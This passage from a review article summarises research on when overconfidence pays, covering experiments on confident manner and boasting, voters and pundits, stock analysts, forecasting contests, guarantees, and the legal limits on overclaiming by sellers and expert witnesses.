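| Women, recognising emotions | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Men, manner shown in person | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

The confident candidates led at first in every version. Once the scores came out, those who had made a confident statement lost their lead, but those who had only looked confident kept almost all of it.

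Seeing the scores also lowered participants' opinion of the candidates who had only looked confident. In the first experiment, participants rated each man's appeal as a partner on a six-point scale. The man who had boasted fell from 4.39 to 2.80, and the man who had only looked confident fell almost as far, from 4.12 to 2.82. Much of the difference in how the two men compared with their cautious rivals came from the rivals' ratings. The rival who had predicted a poor score stayed at 3.19, presumably because he had been right, whereas the one who had merely looked timid fell from 3.07 to 2.45. So some of the apparent penalty for boasting was really credit to the rival for admitting doubt, which a timid manner didn't earn. But in the version with face-to-face meetings, the boastful candidate's own rating fell about twice as far as that of the candidate who only looked confident.

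Participants also had little reason to drop the confident-looking man, since both candidates had the same practice score. The experiments show that people still favor the more confident of two equally poor performers, but not that they would choose confidence over a better record. In Sah and colleagues' studies, a better record easily outweighed confidence.

### Deniability

If deniability protects people who only look confident, audiences should believe them when they deny having been confident. In another experiment, with 462 participants, both candidates said that they had expected their poor scores and had never been confident. Participants rated how believable each man was on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the man who had looked confident 3.63 and the one who had said he was confident 2.33.

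People might also forgive a confident manner just because they like it. Tenney and colleagues tested this by showing everyone the same videos and changing only what participants thought they were seeing. One video showed a man nodding as he tapped answers smoothly into a tablet, and the other showed a man hesitating and moving his head from side to side. Half of the participants believed the men were taking the emotion test, and the rest believed the men were rating products online.

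Before the scores came out, large majorities in both groups chose the confident man (83% and 77%). Afterwards, 63% of those who thought he had been rating products still chose him, compared with only 47% of those who thought he had been taking the test. His nods therefore lost him more support when they seemed to express confidence in answers that turned out to be poor. Even in that group he did not fall clearly behind, since the cautious man's 53% was not significantly better than an even split.

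In the last experiment, 302 students played managers and watched five-second clips of two employees giving advice on business decisions, such as adding a new product line. One was sure of both of his recommendations and the other was sure of only one. Each turned out to be right once and wrong once. Among students who could hear the clips, 83% at first thought the more confident advisor was better at his job. After learning the results, 62% said they would believe the cautious one about a further decision. The confident advisor's firm voice counted against him even though he never said how sure he was, because he used it while making a specific recommendation.

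Other students watched the clips without sound, so they could see that one advisor was more confident but couldn't connect his confidence to a particular recommendation. After learning the results, 57% of them believed the more confident advisor about the further decision, which wasn't significantly different from half. They had recognised that he was confident about his decisions as well as in general. Deniability seems to have protected him because they couldn't say which claim he had been too sure of.

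It is useful to distinguish confidence that people can attach to a checkable claim from confidence that they can't. Words can also be too vague to check. Almost no result could contradict a consultant who writes that a merger "should create significant value over time."

### When overconfidence stops paying

The results of these experiments differ mostly because the designs varied in how easily participants could learn the truth, how specific the claim was, and what participants had to do with the information.

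| Study | How the truth came out | What the speaker claimed | What the audience had to do | Overconfident speaker afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett, on the mock jurors | The researchers revealed it | Specific facts | Judge the witness | Less credible than an uncertain one |
| Sah and colleagues, free feedback | After every guess | 95% for a ten-pound range | Guess weights for a prize | Less credible, about as influential |
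| Sah and colleagues, feedback for sale | Only if they paid | 95% for a ten-pound range | Guess weights for a prize | More influential |
| Kennedy, Anderson and Moore | Clear information on performance | Mostly nothing specific | Give or withhold status | No lower in status than accurate people |
| Tenney and colleagues, statements | The researchers revealed it | A score better than most | Choose a partner | Less popular than a cautious rival |
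| Tenney and colleagues, manner | The researchers revealed it | Nothing specific | Choose a partner | More popular than a cautious rival |

People who had to act on the advice were not reliably harsher on advisors who had been wrong. Sah and colleagues' participants gave the confidently wrong advisor lower ratings, but showed no such penalty when they used her advice to compete for a prize.

The partner experiments also give a rough idea of how likely exposure has to be before a boast stops paying. Suppose a weak candidate competes with an equally weak rival who admits to doubts. If she were just as cautious, she would have an even chance of being chosen. If she boasts, the first experiment suggests that 68% of people will choose her when they don't know the scores and 40% when they do. If the scores come out before the choice with probability *q*, her chance of being chosen is

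0.68(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.68 − 0.28*q*

This is better than even as long as *q* is below 64%. In the other three versions, the thresholds are 39%, 61% and 43%. In a single contest, then, a false boast can help a candidate even if there is a good chance that the truth will come out in time. A candidate who only acts confident stays at or above 65% in every version, so exposure alone would not deter her in these experiments.

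These thresholds apply to people who meet once and face no punishment except rejection. An advisor who depends on repeat business could also lose later clients, so a smaller chance of exposure might deter her. Sah and colleagues expect overconfidence to backfire on weather forecasters and sports tipsters, whose past forecasts are easy to check. They expect it to help political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often vague, conditional and slow to come true.

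A client is more likely to find out that an advisor was wrong if he asks her exactly what she predicts, how sure she is and by what date the prediction should come true. But he still has to check her answer, and Sah and colleagues' participants were least likely to check when the advisor sounded most certain.

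## Surveys and field records of voters, pundits and forecasters

Researchers can choose how confident a fictional advisor sounds, but not a senator or a television pundit. Real speakers who sound sure of themselves also differ from their rivals in fame, charm, opinions and ability, any of which could explain their success.

### Truck drivers who rated their own ability

Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in *Overconfidence and Social Signalling*, tested three explanations of overconfidence on trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest. A working paper, *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (2010), describes the study in detail. The trainees took a numeracy test, and 1,016 of them also took a visual-pattern intelligence test. They sat the tests in groups of 20 to 30 who had known each other for more than a week. Before and after each test, they predicted which fifth of their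 group they would finish in, earning $2 for each correct prediction. Well over 60% placed themselves in the top two fifths.

Benoît and Dubra showed that rational, honest people could produce a result like this, so Burks and colleagues used a stricter test. To have the best chance of winning the $2, a trainee should name the fifth she thinks she is most likely to be in. If everyone does this rationally, the people who name a given fifth should come from that fifth more often than from any other.

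The trainees failed this test. In numeracy, only 18% of those who finished in the middle fifth had placed themselves there, as did 27% of the second-lowest fifth and 40% of the lowest. If the fifths were equal in size, a trainee who placed herself in the middle fifth had about a 17% chance of being there and a 38% chance of being in the bottom fifth, so she would have been about twice as likely to win the money by naming the bottom fifth. To check whether luck could explain the failure, the researchers found the pattern closest to the real results that rational people could produce and simulated it 100,000 times. The mismatch was as large as the real one in 0.1% of the simulations for numeracy and 0.5% for intelligence.

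The test assumes that people reason by Bayes' rule, start from the same beliefs and answer honestly. It can't show which of these assumptions was wrong. A trainee may have misjudged his ability, or he may have known better and accepted a lower chance of winning $2 to look clever.

The second explanation was that people protect a good opinion of themselves by avoiding information. Someone who believes she is in the top fifth risks more disappointment by learning her result than someone with a low opinion of herself. The researchers offered to tell trainees their exact score and rank on payday. Contrary to the theory, trainees who thought they had done well were more likely to accept. Rating themselves one fifth higher raised the chance by about 3 percentage points for the intelligence test and almost 6 for numeracy. This is evidence against one kind of self-esteem explanation but not all of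 them, because someone who sincerely believes she did well may look forward to hearing it.

The third explanation was *social signalling*, in which people try to improve their standing with others by overstating their ability. The trainees had filled in a personality questionnaire that measured how much they liked to be dominant. Of those above the median on this scale, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth for intelligence, compared with 33% of those below it. In both groups, 20% were actually in the top fifth. Trainees who worried more rated themselves lower, and those who most wanted to be close to other people were no more confident than the rest.

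This evidence for social signalling is indirect because Burks and colleagues didn't vary the audience. They had promised trainees that the employer would not see anyone's individual data, so it isn't clear whom the trainees were trying to impress, apart from the researchers. The link with dominance could also have other causes. People who think they are clever may take charge more often because of it, or may rate themselves generously on both a personality questionnaire and a test. Rejecting two explanations also doesn't establish the third, since some people may just be bad at judging themselves.

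Burks and colleagues say that the overconfident trainee truck drivers may have been lying, deceiving themselves or both, and that their data can't show which. The Munich experiments are better evidence that an audience causes overconfidence, because the researchers chose at random who would have someone to persuade. The truck driver study is still useful because it had a large sample of working adults, and their overconfidence was associated with a taste for dominance, much as it was with a desire for status in Mayiwar and colleagues' study.

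### Whether voters reward certainty

Moore and Bazerman (2022) argue in *Leadership & overconfidence* that elections can draw candidates into a "confidence arms race". Each candidate tries to sound surer than the others, as Radzevick and Moore's advisors did in the laboratory, until confidence no longer helps voters choose between them.

Moore and Bazerman cite an analysis of speeches by US presidential candidates, in which the more optimistic candidate won nine out of ten elections. They warn that optimism may not have caused the victories, since a president running for re-election in a strong economy has good reason to be optimistic and would probably win anyway. Optimism is also different from certainty, since a candidate can be certain that the country is heading for ruin.

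For *Playing the trump card* (2019), Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues surveyed 254 Americans during the 2016 presidential primaries. Participants rated the confidence and competence of some or all of Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, and said how likely they were to vote for each. They favoured candidates they saw as confident, even among those they considered incompetent, but perceived competence was more than four times as strongly related to their voting intentions. A voter who already likes Sanders may rate him highly on everything, so the survey can't show that seeming confident won anyone votes.

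Ronay and colleagues then used the survey results to simulate what happens when candidates adapt to voters. In each of 2,000 elections, four candidates competed and the three losers copied the winner's level of confidence, with some random error. Confidence and turnout rose steadily, but the most competent candidate won less often over time. The rise in confidence follows almost directly from the assumption that voters hardly ever penalise it. The decline in the most competent candidate's wins may also be partly due to how the simulated voters chose. Each considered the candidates in random order and could vote for the first one who appealed to them, so once nearly every candidate is confident enough to appeal, the order matters more and competence matters less.

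The same researchers found that overconfidence also helps applicants for leadership roles at work, though perhaps not by much. In a field study, human resources consultants were more likely to recommend overconfident candidates for an advertised leadership job. In an experiment, 725 people watched silent 30-second clips of students giving job talks, each paired with a strong or weak résumé. A strong résumé raised a candidate's leadership rating by about 1.3 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the student's overconfidence, measured by a general knowledge test, raised it by only 0.07.

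Experiments that vary how sure a candidate sounds are a better test of whether voters reward certainty itself. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't show a general preference for certainty. *The Political Consequences of Communicating Uncertainty* (Tingley and Tomz, 2014) reports three survey experiments about climate change. In the first, 1,814 American adults each saw four pairs of fictional candidates and chose one from each pair. The experiment randomly varied the candidates' party, sex, education and how sure they were that global warming was or was not happening.

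Voters preferred candidates who were about as sure as the voters themselves. The table shows how many percentage points of support a candidate on the voter's own side lost by expressing more or less certainty than the voter felt.

| Voter's own view | Share of voters | Candidate extremely sure | Candidate somewhat sure | Candidate doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely sure it is happening | 44% | 0 | 11 | 30 |
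| Somewhat sure it is happening | 31% | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| Somewhat sure it is not | 8% | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Extremely sure it is not | 7% | 0 | 2 | 16 |

The remaining 10% of voters didn't know whether warming was happening. They accepted candidates who were somewhat sure that it was, but took 21 points off those who were extremely sure.

A candidate who goes from "extremely sure" to "somewhat sure" that warming is happening therefore loses support among the surest believers and gains it among the less sure and the undecided. Tingley and Tomz calculated that "somewhat sure" was the best position overall, though "extremely sure" did nearly as well. The best position would change with the electorate, so in a party primary where most voters were extremely sure, a candidate would do better by sounding extremely sure.

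Voters may have been reacting to the candidates' politics rather than their confidence, since a candidate who is extremely sure that the planet is warming will probably want to do more about it than one who is only somewhat sure. Tingley and Tomz's third experiment partly avoids this problem because the candidate proposed the same policy in every version. In it, 1,499 adults read a speech by a fictional Democrat who wanted new laws to reduce fossil fuel use. In some versions, he was "completely certain" that warming would flood coastal cities and "absolutely sure" that the laws would help. In others, he put the odds of one or both at about 80%. The fully certain candidate scored 54 out of 100 for likability, and the other three versions scored within two points of that. Voters didn't mind an 80% chance, but Tingley and Tomz say voters might object to a candidate who was much less sure.

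A confident manner may help candidates more than definite statements do. Dumitrescu, Gidengil and Stolle tested this in *Candidate Confidence and Electoral Appeal* (2014) with Canadians who already liked the candidate's party. As Democratic Audit UK explains in *Politicians who do not appear confident...*, they hired an actor to give a good speech and a poor one, each once confidently and once not. In the confident versions he stood upright with open arms and firm gestures, and in the others he hunched forward with his hands crossed. Confident body language raised participants' ratings of his qualifications by 6 percentage points and of his chances of winning by 10. The better speech raised each by about 6.

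People can expect a candidate to win without wanting to vote for him, but the two may be connected in primaries, where party members often look for someone who can beat the other side. If they think confident candidates are more electable, they may choose one for that reason even if his manner doesn't impress them.

These experiments lasted minutes, whereas voters can watch a politician for years. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, cite earlier research that found higher public approval for members of the US House of Representatives when they expressed uncertainty in floor debates. But popular members may feel freer to admit doubt, so the approval could have come first. Admitting uncertainty may also help a government later, if things turn out badly. *Public reactions to communication of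 uncertainty* reports a two-stage online experiment on COVID-19 vaccines with 2,165 people, which tested whether people react less negatively to disappointing results if they have been warned that the results may disappoint. The findings suggest that governments should be open about uncertainty.

Politicians may exaggerate whether or not it wins them votes. *Elections, Ability, and Candidate Honesty* (Woon and Kanthak, 2016) reports laboratory elections in which participants could exaggerate their own ability. They exaggerated more when winning office paid well, but even when candidates and voters had the same interests, only about half told the truth. Candidates might therefore keep trying to sound more confident than each other just because they believe voters want it.

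### Pundits who get attention

Television producers and newspaper editors decide which experts the public hears from, and they rarely need those experts to be right. In *The problem with punditry*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock writes that 20 years of research led him to think sceptics about punditry were closer to the truth than optimists. The sceptics think the media care more about pleasing their audience than about accuracy, in which case the most famous pundits could be the least accurate. The optimists think competition will weed out pundits with bad records.

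Begley reports in *Why pundits get things wrong* that Tetlock studied 82,361 predictions by 284 pundits. Accuracy was unrelated to whether they had a doctorate, had policy experience or leaned left or right. The best predictor was fame, and pundits who got more media attention were less accurate. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock as saying that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues". The New Yorker describes a milder finding, that the press gives more coverage to pundits who give interesting interviews, and that being interesting is only weakly related to accuracy.

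One possible reason is that the media like a particular style of thinking. Tetlock's *Expert political judgment* (2006) reports that experts who tended to weigh one side against the other were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The second correlation is modest, as differences in this style of thinking accounted for about 8% of the variation in experts' prominence.

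Tetlock notes that the influence could run both ways, because overconfident experts may be more quotable but may also seek out more attention. Extreme opinions might also explain the attention they get. A pundit who predicts that a government will fall by September gives a producer something to argue about, while one who says it could go either way does not. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that the media flock to pundits who combine confidence with a powerful story. If the story attracts the media, a less confident expert with an equally good story might get just as much attention.

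In *Pundits* (2013), Ben Smith and Jadrian Wooten compared the confidence and accuracy of sports predictions made on Twitter by professionals with verified accounts and amateurs who claimed some expertise. Shannon (2013), in *For pundits its better to be confident*, reproduces a news report of their results. Professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss. The professionals were also more confident. Smith and Wooten concluded that confidence did more than accuracy to win followers.

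Sports results come out within hours, so followers could have checked these pundits much more easily than most clients can check an advisor, but they may not have wanted to. Fans can follow an account for free, and they may enjoy bold predictions without betting on them. Confident pundits may also be funnier, post more often or have a television show that brings in followers. Smith and Wooten didn't assign confidence at random, so they can't rule out these explanations. Accuracy may also have had little chance to affect who gained followers if few of the pundits were right often enough to stand out.

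### Sharing scientific findings

Pundits who differ in confidence also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. Stavrova and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing tweets from the same person. They collected tweets posted between November 2017 and January 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper", and used a language model to score how uncertain each one sounded. The main analysis covered more than 2.1 million tweets by about 888,000 users.

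When a person wrote a tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than their usual tweets, other users shared it about 4% less. Tweets by people who generally wrote with more uncertainty were shared about 10% less per standard deviation, but those people may have differed from other users in many ways, so the 4% figure is better evidence about wording. It is a small difference, though in Stavrova and colleagues' model, having 43,000 more followers is associated with a difference of about the same size.

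The strength of the findings might explain a difference between two tweets by the same author, though fame and charisma can't easily do so. People should sound surer about better evidence, and readers are right to share it more. The study didn't measure whether each tweet's certainty was justified. One of the tweets that scored as most certain said that a study "proves that there is no need" for a second vaccine booster, because 99.4% of participants still had a good immune response a year after the first. That looks like an overclaim, since an immune response doesn't show how well people are protected, but other confident tweets may have been accurate.

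Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the underlying finding the same. They had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of ten tweets, and showed 292 people one version of each. For example, the certain version of one tweet read that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" protein absorption, while the uncertain version read that the probiotic "might potentially enhance" it. People were less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39).

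The confident version of the probiotic tweet also promised a bigger benefit, so readers may have responded to that as well as to the certainty. The uncertain version used two hedging words in a row, which few scientists would do. Because nobody saw the original tweets, the experiment can't show whether hedging put readers off or exaggeration drew them in. The results fit Gaertig and Simmons's findings on vague expressions of doubt, which suggest that a tweet with a range or a percentage might put readers off less.

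Sharing is also a different reward from trust. Participants' willingness to share a tweet depended on whether they believed it and whether they thought it would interest their followers and be useful to them. Someone who wants scientific findings to spread therefore has a reason to overstate them even if readers aren't fully convinced.

### Stock analysts and their employers

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and the companies later publish the actual figures. The analysts' employers can therefore check their accuracy, and have good reason to if clients pay for reliable forecasts. In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik (2003) compared American analysts' forecasts with their later moves between brokerage firms. They found that more accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious firm.

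Among equally accurate analysts, those who made more optimistic forecasts than their peers were also more likely to move up. Suppose a company earns $10 a share after one analyst forecast $11 and another forecast $9. Both were off by $1, but the first would have better career prospects.

Brokerage firms earn commission when clients trade, and some also earn fees for underwriting, which means helping companies sell new shares. Optimistic forecasts help with both, so firms have a financial reason to favor them. Hong and Kubik found that analysts' careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism when they covered shares their own firm had underwritten, and also during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Simply mistaking optimism for skill would not easily explain why firms rewarded optimism more when they had shares to sell.

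Other factors could explain part of the pattern. Company managers may talk more openly to analysts who write favourably about them, and other firms may value those contacts. Optimistic analysts may also be more ambitious or better at selling themselves in interviews.

Hong and Kubik's results show that a forecaster's employer can reward bias even when it can measure accuracy. They are weaker evidence about overconfidence, because an optimistic forecast need not be a confident one. An analyst can predict $11 a share while admitting that she is far from sure. The experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model care only about seeming well informed, but an analyst whose firm wants to sell the shares can benefit from a high forecast even if it does nothing for her reputation for accuracy.

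## How markets, courts and professions penalise overclaiming

Brokerage firms could check their analysts' forecasts against company results, but they still promoted the optimists because optimism helped sell shares. Exaggeration is penalised only when somebody can expose it and has a reason to do so. A *counterincentive* is any penalty or reward that makes an inflated claim less worthwhile. The main counterincentives differ in who checks the claims and who bears the loss.

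| Counterincentive | Who checks | What they check | Who loses if the claim was inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored forecasts | The organiser | Stated probabilities against outcomes | The forecaster, in rank or pay |
| Guarantee or contingent fee | The customer | Whether the work succeeded | The seller |
| Misrepresentation law | The customer, then a court | A specific statement | The seller, in damages |
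| Advertising rules | A regulator | The advertiser's evidence | The advertiser |
| Cross-examination and opposing experts | The other side | The witness's methods and certainty | The side that called the witness |
| Jury instructions | The jurors | The grounds for a witness's confidence | The side that called the witness |

### Track records and scored forecasts

A client can learn from an advisor's track record only if the advisor's past claims were definite enough to score. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament for which its staff wrote questions with clear answers, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The Good Judgment Project, one of the competing research groups, recruited volunteers, scored their probabilities with a proper scoring rule and ranked the volunteers on leaderboards.

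Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts made by 2,860 volunteers over three years. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were more overconfident at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time and those made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

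These forecasters were much better calibrated than the experts in Tetlock's earlier research, who had no reward for accuracy and little clear feedback. But scoring may not be the reason. The project scored everybody, so there was no unscored group for comparison, and the volunteers were unusually well educated and keen. Forecasters with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. An hour of randomly assigned training did help, cutting overconfidence among people working alone from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0.

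### How a contest can reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy for someone who wants a high score, but it may not be for someone who wants the highest score in a competition. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who thinks it has a 90% chance.

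If the 80% forecaster, Dana, knows that her rival will say "90%", she can quadruple her chance of winning by exaggerating, though this makes her expected score worse. If she says "80%", she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says "95%", she beats him if it does happen, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed more generally that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically push their probabilities towards 0 or 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen's finding that competition makes no difference doesn't apply here, because they assumed that the rewards don't all go to one person.

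Real contestants play to win in this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. He told Kaggle that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Paying every forecaster according to their score would remove the problem, but Witkowski and colleagues note that organisers rarely do this outside laboratories. One large prize attracts more publicity and is simpler to pay. They also proved that if a contest has a single prize and its rules involve no randomness, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy.

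Their solution is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is

½ × (1 + own score − rival's score)

Dana can't change her rival's score, so her best chance is to maximise her own expected score, which she does by telling the truth. The table compares her options when the score is 1 minus the squared error.

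| Dana says | Expected squared error | Chance of winning if the highest score wins | Chance of winning the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.160 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 0.183 | 80% | 49.4% |

The lottery rewards honesty by only about one percentage point, and the worse forecaster often wins. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each one and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster then becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best strategy as long as learning one event's result wouldn't change a forecaster's mind about another.

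Most organisers haven't adopted anything like this. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), giving the prize to the highest total score is still the most popular method. Even if everyone is honest, the winner may not be a good person to hire. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments with many contestants and found that the winner is less likely than people would expect to be one of the best forecasters. In a big enough field, somebody less accurate will probably have a lucky run.

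### Guarantees and contingent fees

A seller can make a claim more believable by agreeing to pay if it turns out to be false. Suppose a roofer gains 20 in extra profit by promising a refund of 100 if his repair fails. If the repair has a probability *p* of succeeding, the promise is worth this much to him on average:

20 − 100(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 80%. A customer who knows these figures can infer that the roofer thinks his chance of success is above 80%. She could infer nothing from the words "I'm 80% sure", because any roofer can say them for free.

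Guarantees could also help clients when every advisor claims to be right 80% of the time, including those who are right only 60% of the time. If offering a refund of 75 for wrong advice brings in 20 of extra profit, an 80% advisor gains 5 on average by offering it and a 60% advisor loses 10. Only the better advisors will offer the refund, so clients can identify them.

A refund promise deters overclaiming only if customers collect the refund. If only half of the dissatisfied customers ask for their money, the roofer's expected cost halves and the promise is profitable whenever his chance of success is above 60%. The promise also does little to deter a seller who expects to go bankrupt, because he doesn't expect to pay the refunds.

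The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. When Louisa Carlill caught influenza and claimed the money, the company argued that the promise was only sales talk. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the English Court of Appeal made it pay, partly because of the deposit.

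A guarantee shows what the seller believes, but he may be wrong. A roofer who sincerely thinks he succeeds 90% of the time, but succeeds only 60% of the time, expects to gain 10 from each guarantee and instead loses 20 on average. His sincerity may have helped him win customers, as von Hippel and Trivers would predict, but it doesn't reduce the refunds. If he keeps offering guarantees, he will either lower his estimate of his success rate or run out of money.

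Contingent fees work in a similar way. Suppose a lawyer will get a third of a $90,000 award if her client wins and nothing if he loses, and the case will take $15,000 worth of her time. She should accept only if she thinks the chance of winning is above 50%. If she tells the client he has a 90% chance, her willingness to take the case is evidence only that she thinks the chance is above 50%. A lawyer who charges by the hour gets paid whatever happens, so her willingness to take the case reveals even less.

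Paying people by results can also make exaggeration worse if they can affect the result by persuading others. An expert witness who was paid only when her side won would profit from sounding surer than she was. Most American jurisdictions therefore forbid contingent fees for expert witnesses, as the American Bar Association notes in its comments on Rule 3.4 of its model rules for lawyers.

### Liability for false and unsupported claims

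Customers can sometimes recover their losses even if the seller never promised a refund. The seller's sincerity matters more for some kinds of claims than for others.

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tram company had told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. This required the government's consent, which the directors honestly expected to get, but the government refused. The House of Lords held that this wasn't fraud, because fraud requires a person to make a false statement knowing it is false, without believing it is true, or without caring whether it is true. Someone who has come to believe his own exaggeration therefore has a defence against a claim of fraud.

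Under section 2(1) of the UK's Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone who induces another person to sign a contract by making a false statement of fact can owe damages even without fraud. To avoid them, the speaker has to prove that he believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to believe it, so someone who exaggerates sincerely but carelessly can be liable.

Forecasts are harder to bring under this rule because they are not statements of existing fact, but experts can be liable for careless ones. In *Esso Petroleum v Mardon* (1976), Esso had told a prospective tenant that a petrol station would sell about 200,000 gallons a year. The station sold 78,000 in its first fifteen months. The Court of Appeal held Esso liable because it had special expertise and hadn't taken reasonable care over the estimate. Esso had not guaranteed the figure, so it would not have been liable for a careful forecast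 that turned out wrong.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. It set out this requirement in its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. An advertiser who says that "tests prove" something must have the tests. The rule comes close to a ban on overclaiming, because an advertiser can break it with a claim that later turns out to be true.

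The amount of exaggeration these laws prevent is hard to measure because nobody records the claims that sellers decide not to make. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so customers who have lost small sums rarely sue. The regulator can act for thousands of these customers at once, but it can investigate only a small share of advertisements.

### Why puffery escapes

Courts generally don't hold sellers liable for *puffery*, praise so vague or exaggerated that a reasonable buyer wouldn't rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v Papa John's* (2000), a US federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. The court thought the slogan could become misleading when Papa John's used it next to specific comparisons of sauce and dough, but Pizza Hut hadn't proved that those comparisons affected what customers bought.

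Courts have good reason to tolerate vague praise, since no judge can measure whether one pizza is better than another and most people know that companies praise their own products. But the rule gives sellers a reason to replace checkable claims with vague ones. A consultant who promises to cut a client's costs by 30% may have to defend the figure in court, and can avoid that risk by promising to "transform the business" instead.

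A confident manner carries even less legal risk than empty praise, because it contains no statement that a court could find false. A client who hired an advisor for her firm voice and relaxed posture would have nothing to sue over. The law assumes that buyers don't rely on empty praise, which may be roughly right for slogans, but Tenney and colleagues' experiments showed that people do rely on manner.

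Stated confidence can also be hard to challenge in court, because judging calibration takes a series of forecasts and a lawsuit is usually about one. American courts look instead at the speaker's reasons. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over a sincere opinion in a company's share-offering documents just because it proves wrong. They may be able to sue if the company left out facts about how it formed the opinion, for example that it hadn't consulted a lawyer before saying it believed its conduct was lawful.

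### Limiting and challenging expert witnesses

Perjury laws don't deter sincere overconfidence in court. Section 1621 of the US federal criminal code defines perjury as wilfully stating something material that one does not believe to be true, so a witness who is certain but wrong has not committed perjury.

Judges can, however, stop an expert from claiming too much. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) is an account by the reporter of the committee that revised the main US federal rule on expert testimony. He found that forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about 25% of reported federal criminal cases, and drafted an explicit ban on doing so. The committee rejected the ban, which the Justice Department opposed and some members feared would lead to endless arguments over wording, such as whether an expert may say that a driver "definitely" caused an accident.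 The final rule requires an expert's opinion to reflect a reliable application of reliable methods. Under an accompanying note, forensic experts should avoid claims of 100% certainty when their method is subjective.

Milder wording may not change what jurors conclude. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) varied how an expert linked a bullet to the defendant's gun, with 200 mock jurors for each version. Guilty verdicts fell only when the expert said that he could not exclude the gun. A later study, described in the *State v. Kimberley* ruling quoted by Stetson University (2025), had similar results. The share of participants who voted guilty was 47.3% when the expert identified the gun, 47.6% when he said the evidence was "consistent with" it, and 32.7% when he said he "cannot exclude" it.

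The drop to 32.7% doesn't mean those jurors judged the evidence more accurately. An expert could say "cannot exclude" whether one gun in two or one gun in ten thousand would fit the evidence, so the phrase understates strong evidence.

How an expert phrases a match seems to matter less than whether he admits he could be wrong. Garrett and Mitchell (2013), in *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence*, tested phrases ranging from a plain "match" to claims of near certainty, and found that the wording made little difference to how guilty people thought the suspect was. But people gave the evidence less weight when the examiner admitted he could be mistaken, whether he volunteered this or conceded it under cross-examination.

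Experiments on cross-examination have had mixed results. In Garrett, Scurich and Crozier's study, it made no difference to verdicts. *Juror Certainty about Firearms Evidence* (Cooper, Scanlon and Shooter, 2025) found that cross-examination about criticisms of the field made people less certain of an expert's conclusions, and that further questions from the expert's own side didn't undo this. But the study had only 114 participants and measured certainty rather than verdicts, and a juror can become less certain without changing her vote.

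Cross-examination may work best when the lawyer attacks the evidence rather than the person. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), 192 students in 32 mock juries heard two experts disagree about whether a chemical had caused a man's cancer. One expert relied on a sound study of rats and the other on a study with no control group. Lawyers questioned both experts' credentials and pay for every jury, but for half of them they also exposed the flaws in the weak study. After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the weak expert's credibility at 3.52 out of 6, while the other jurors rated it at 4.36. Those who had heard about the flaws also rated the strong expert slightly higher (5.07 against 4.76), so they had not simply become suspicious of experts.

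Opposing experts have larger effects on verdicts. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025) summarises the results of a study in which Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett gave 1,716 people a robbery case with varying fingerprint testimony.

| Fingerprint testimony | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% |
| Also a defence expert who said the method is subjective | 58% |
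| Also a defence expert who found the print inconclusive | 38% |
| Also a defence expert who said the print was not the defendant's | 32% |

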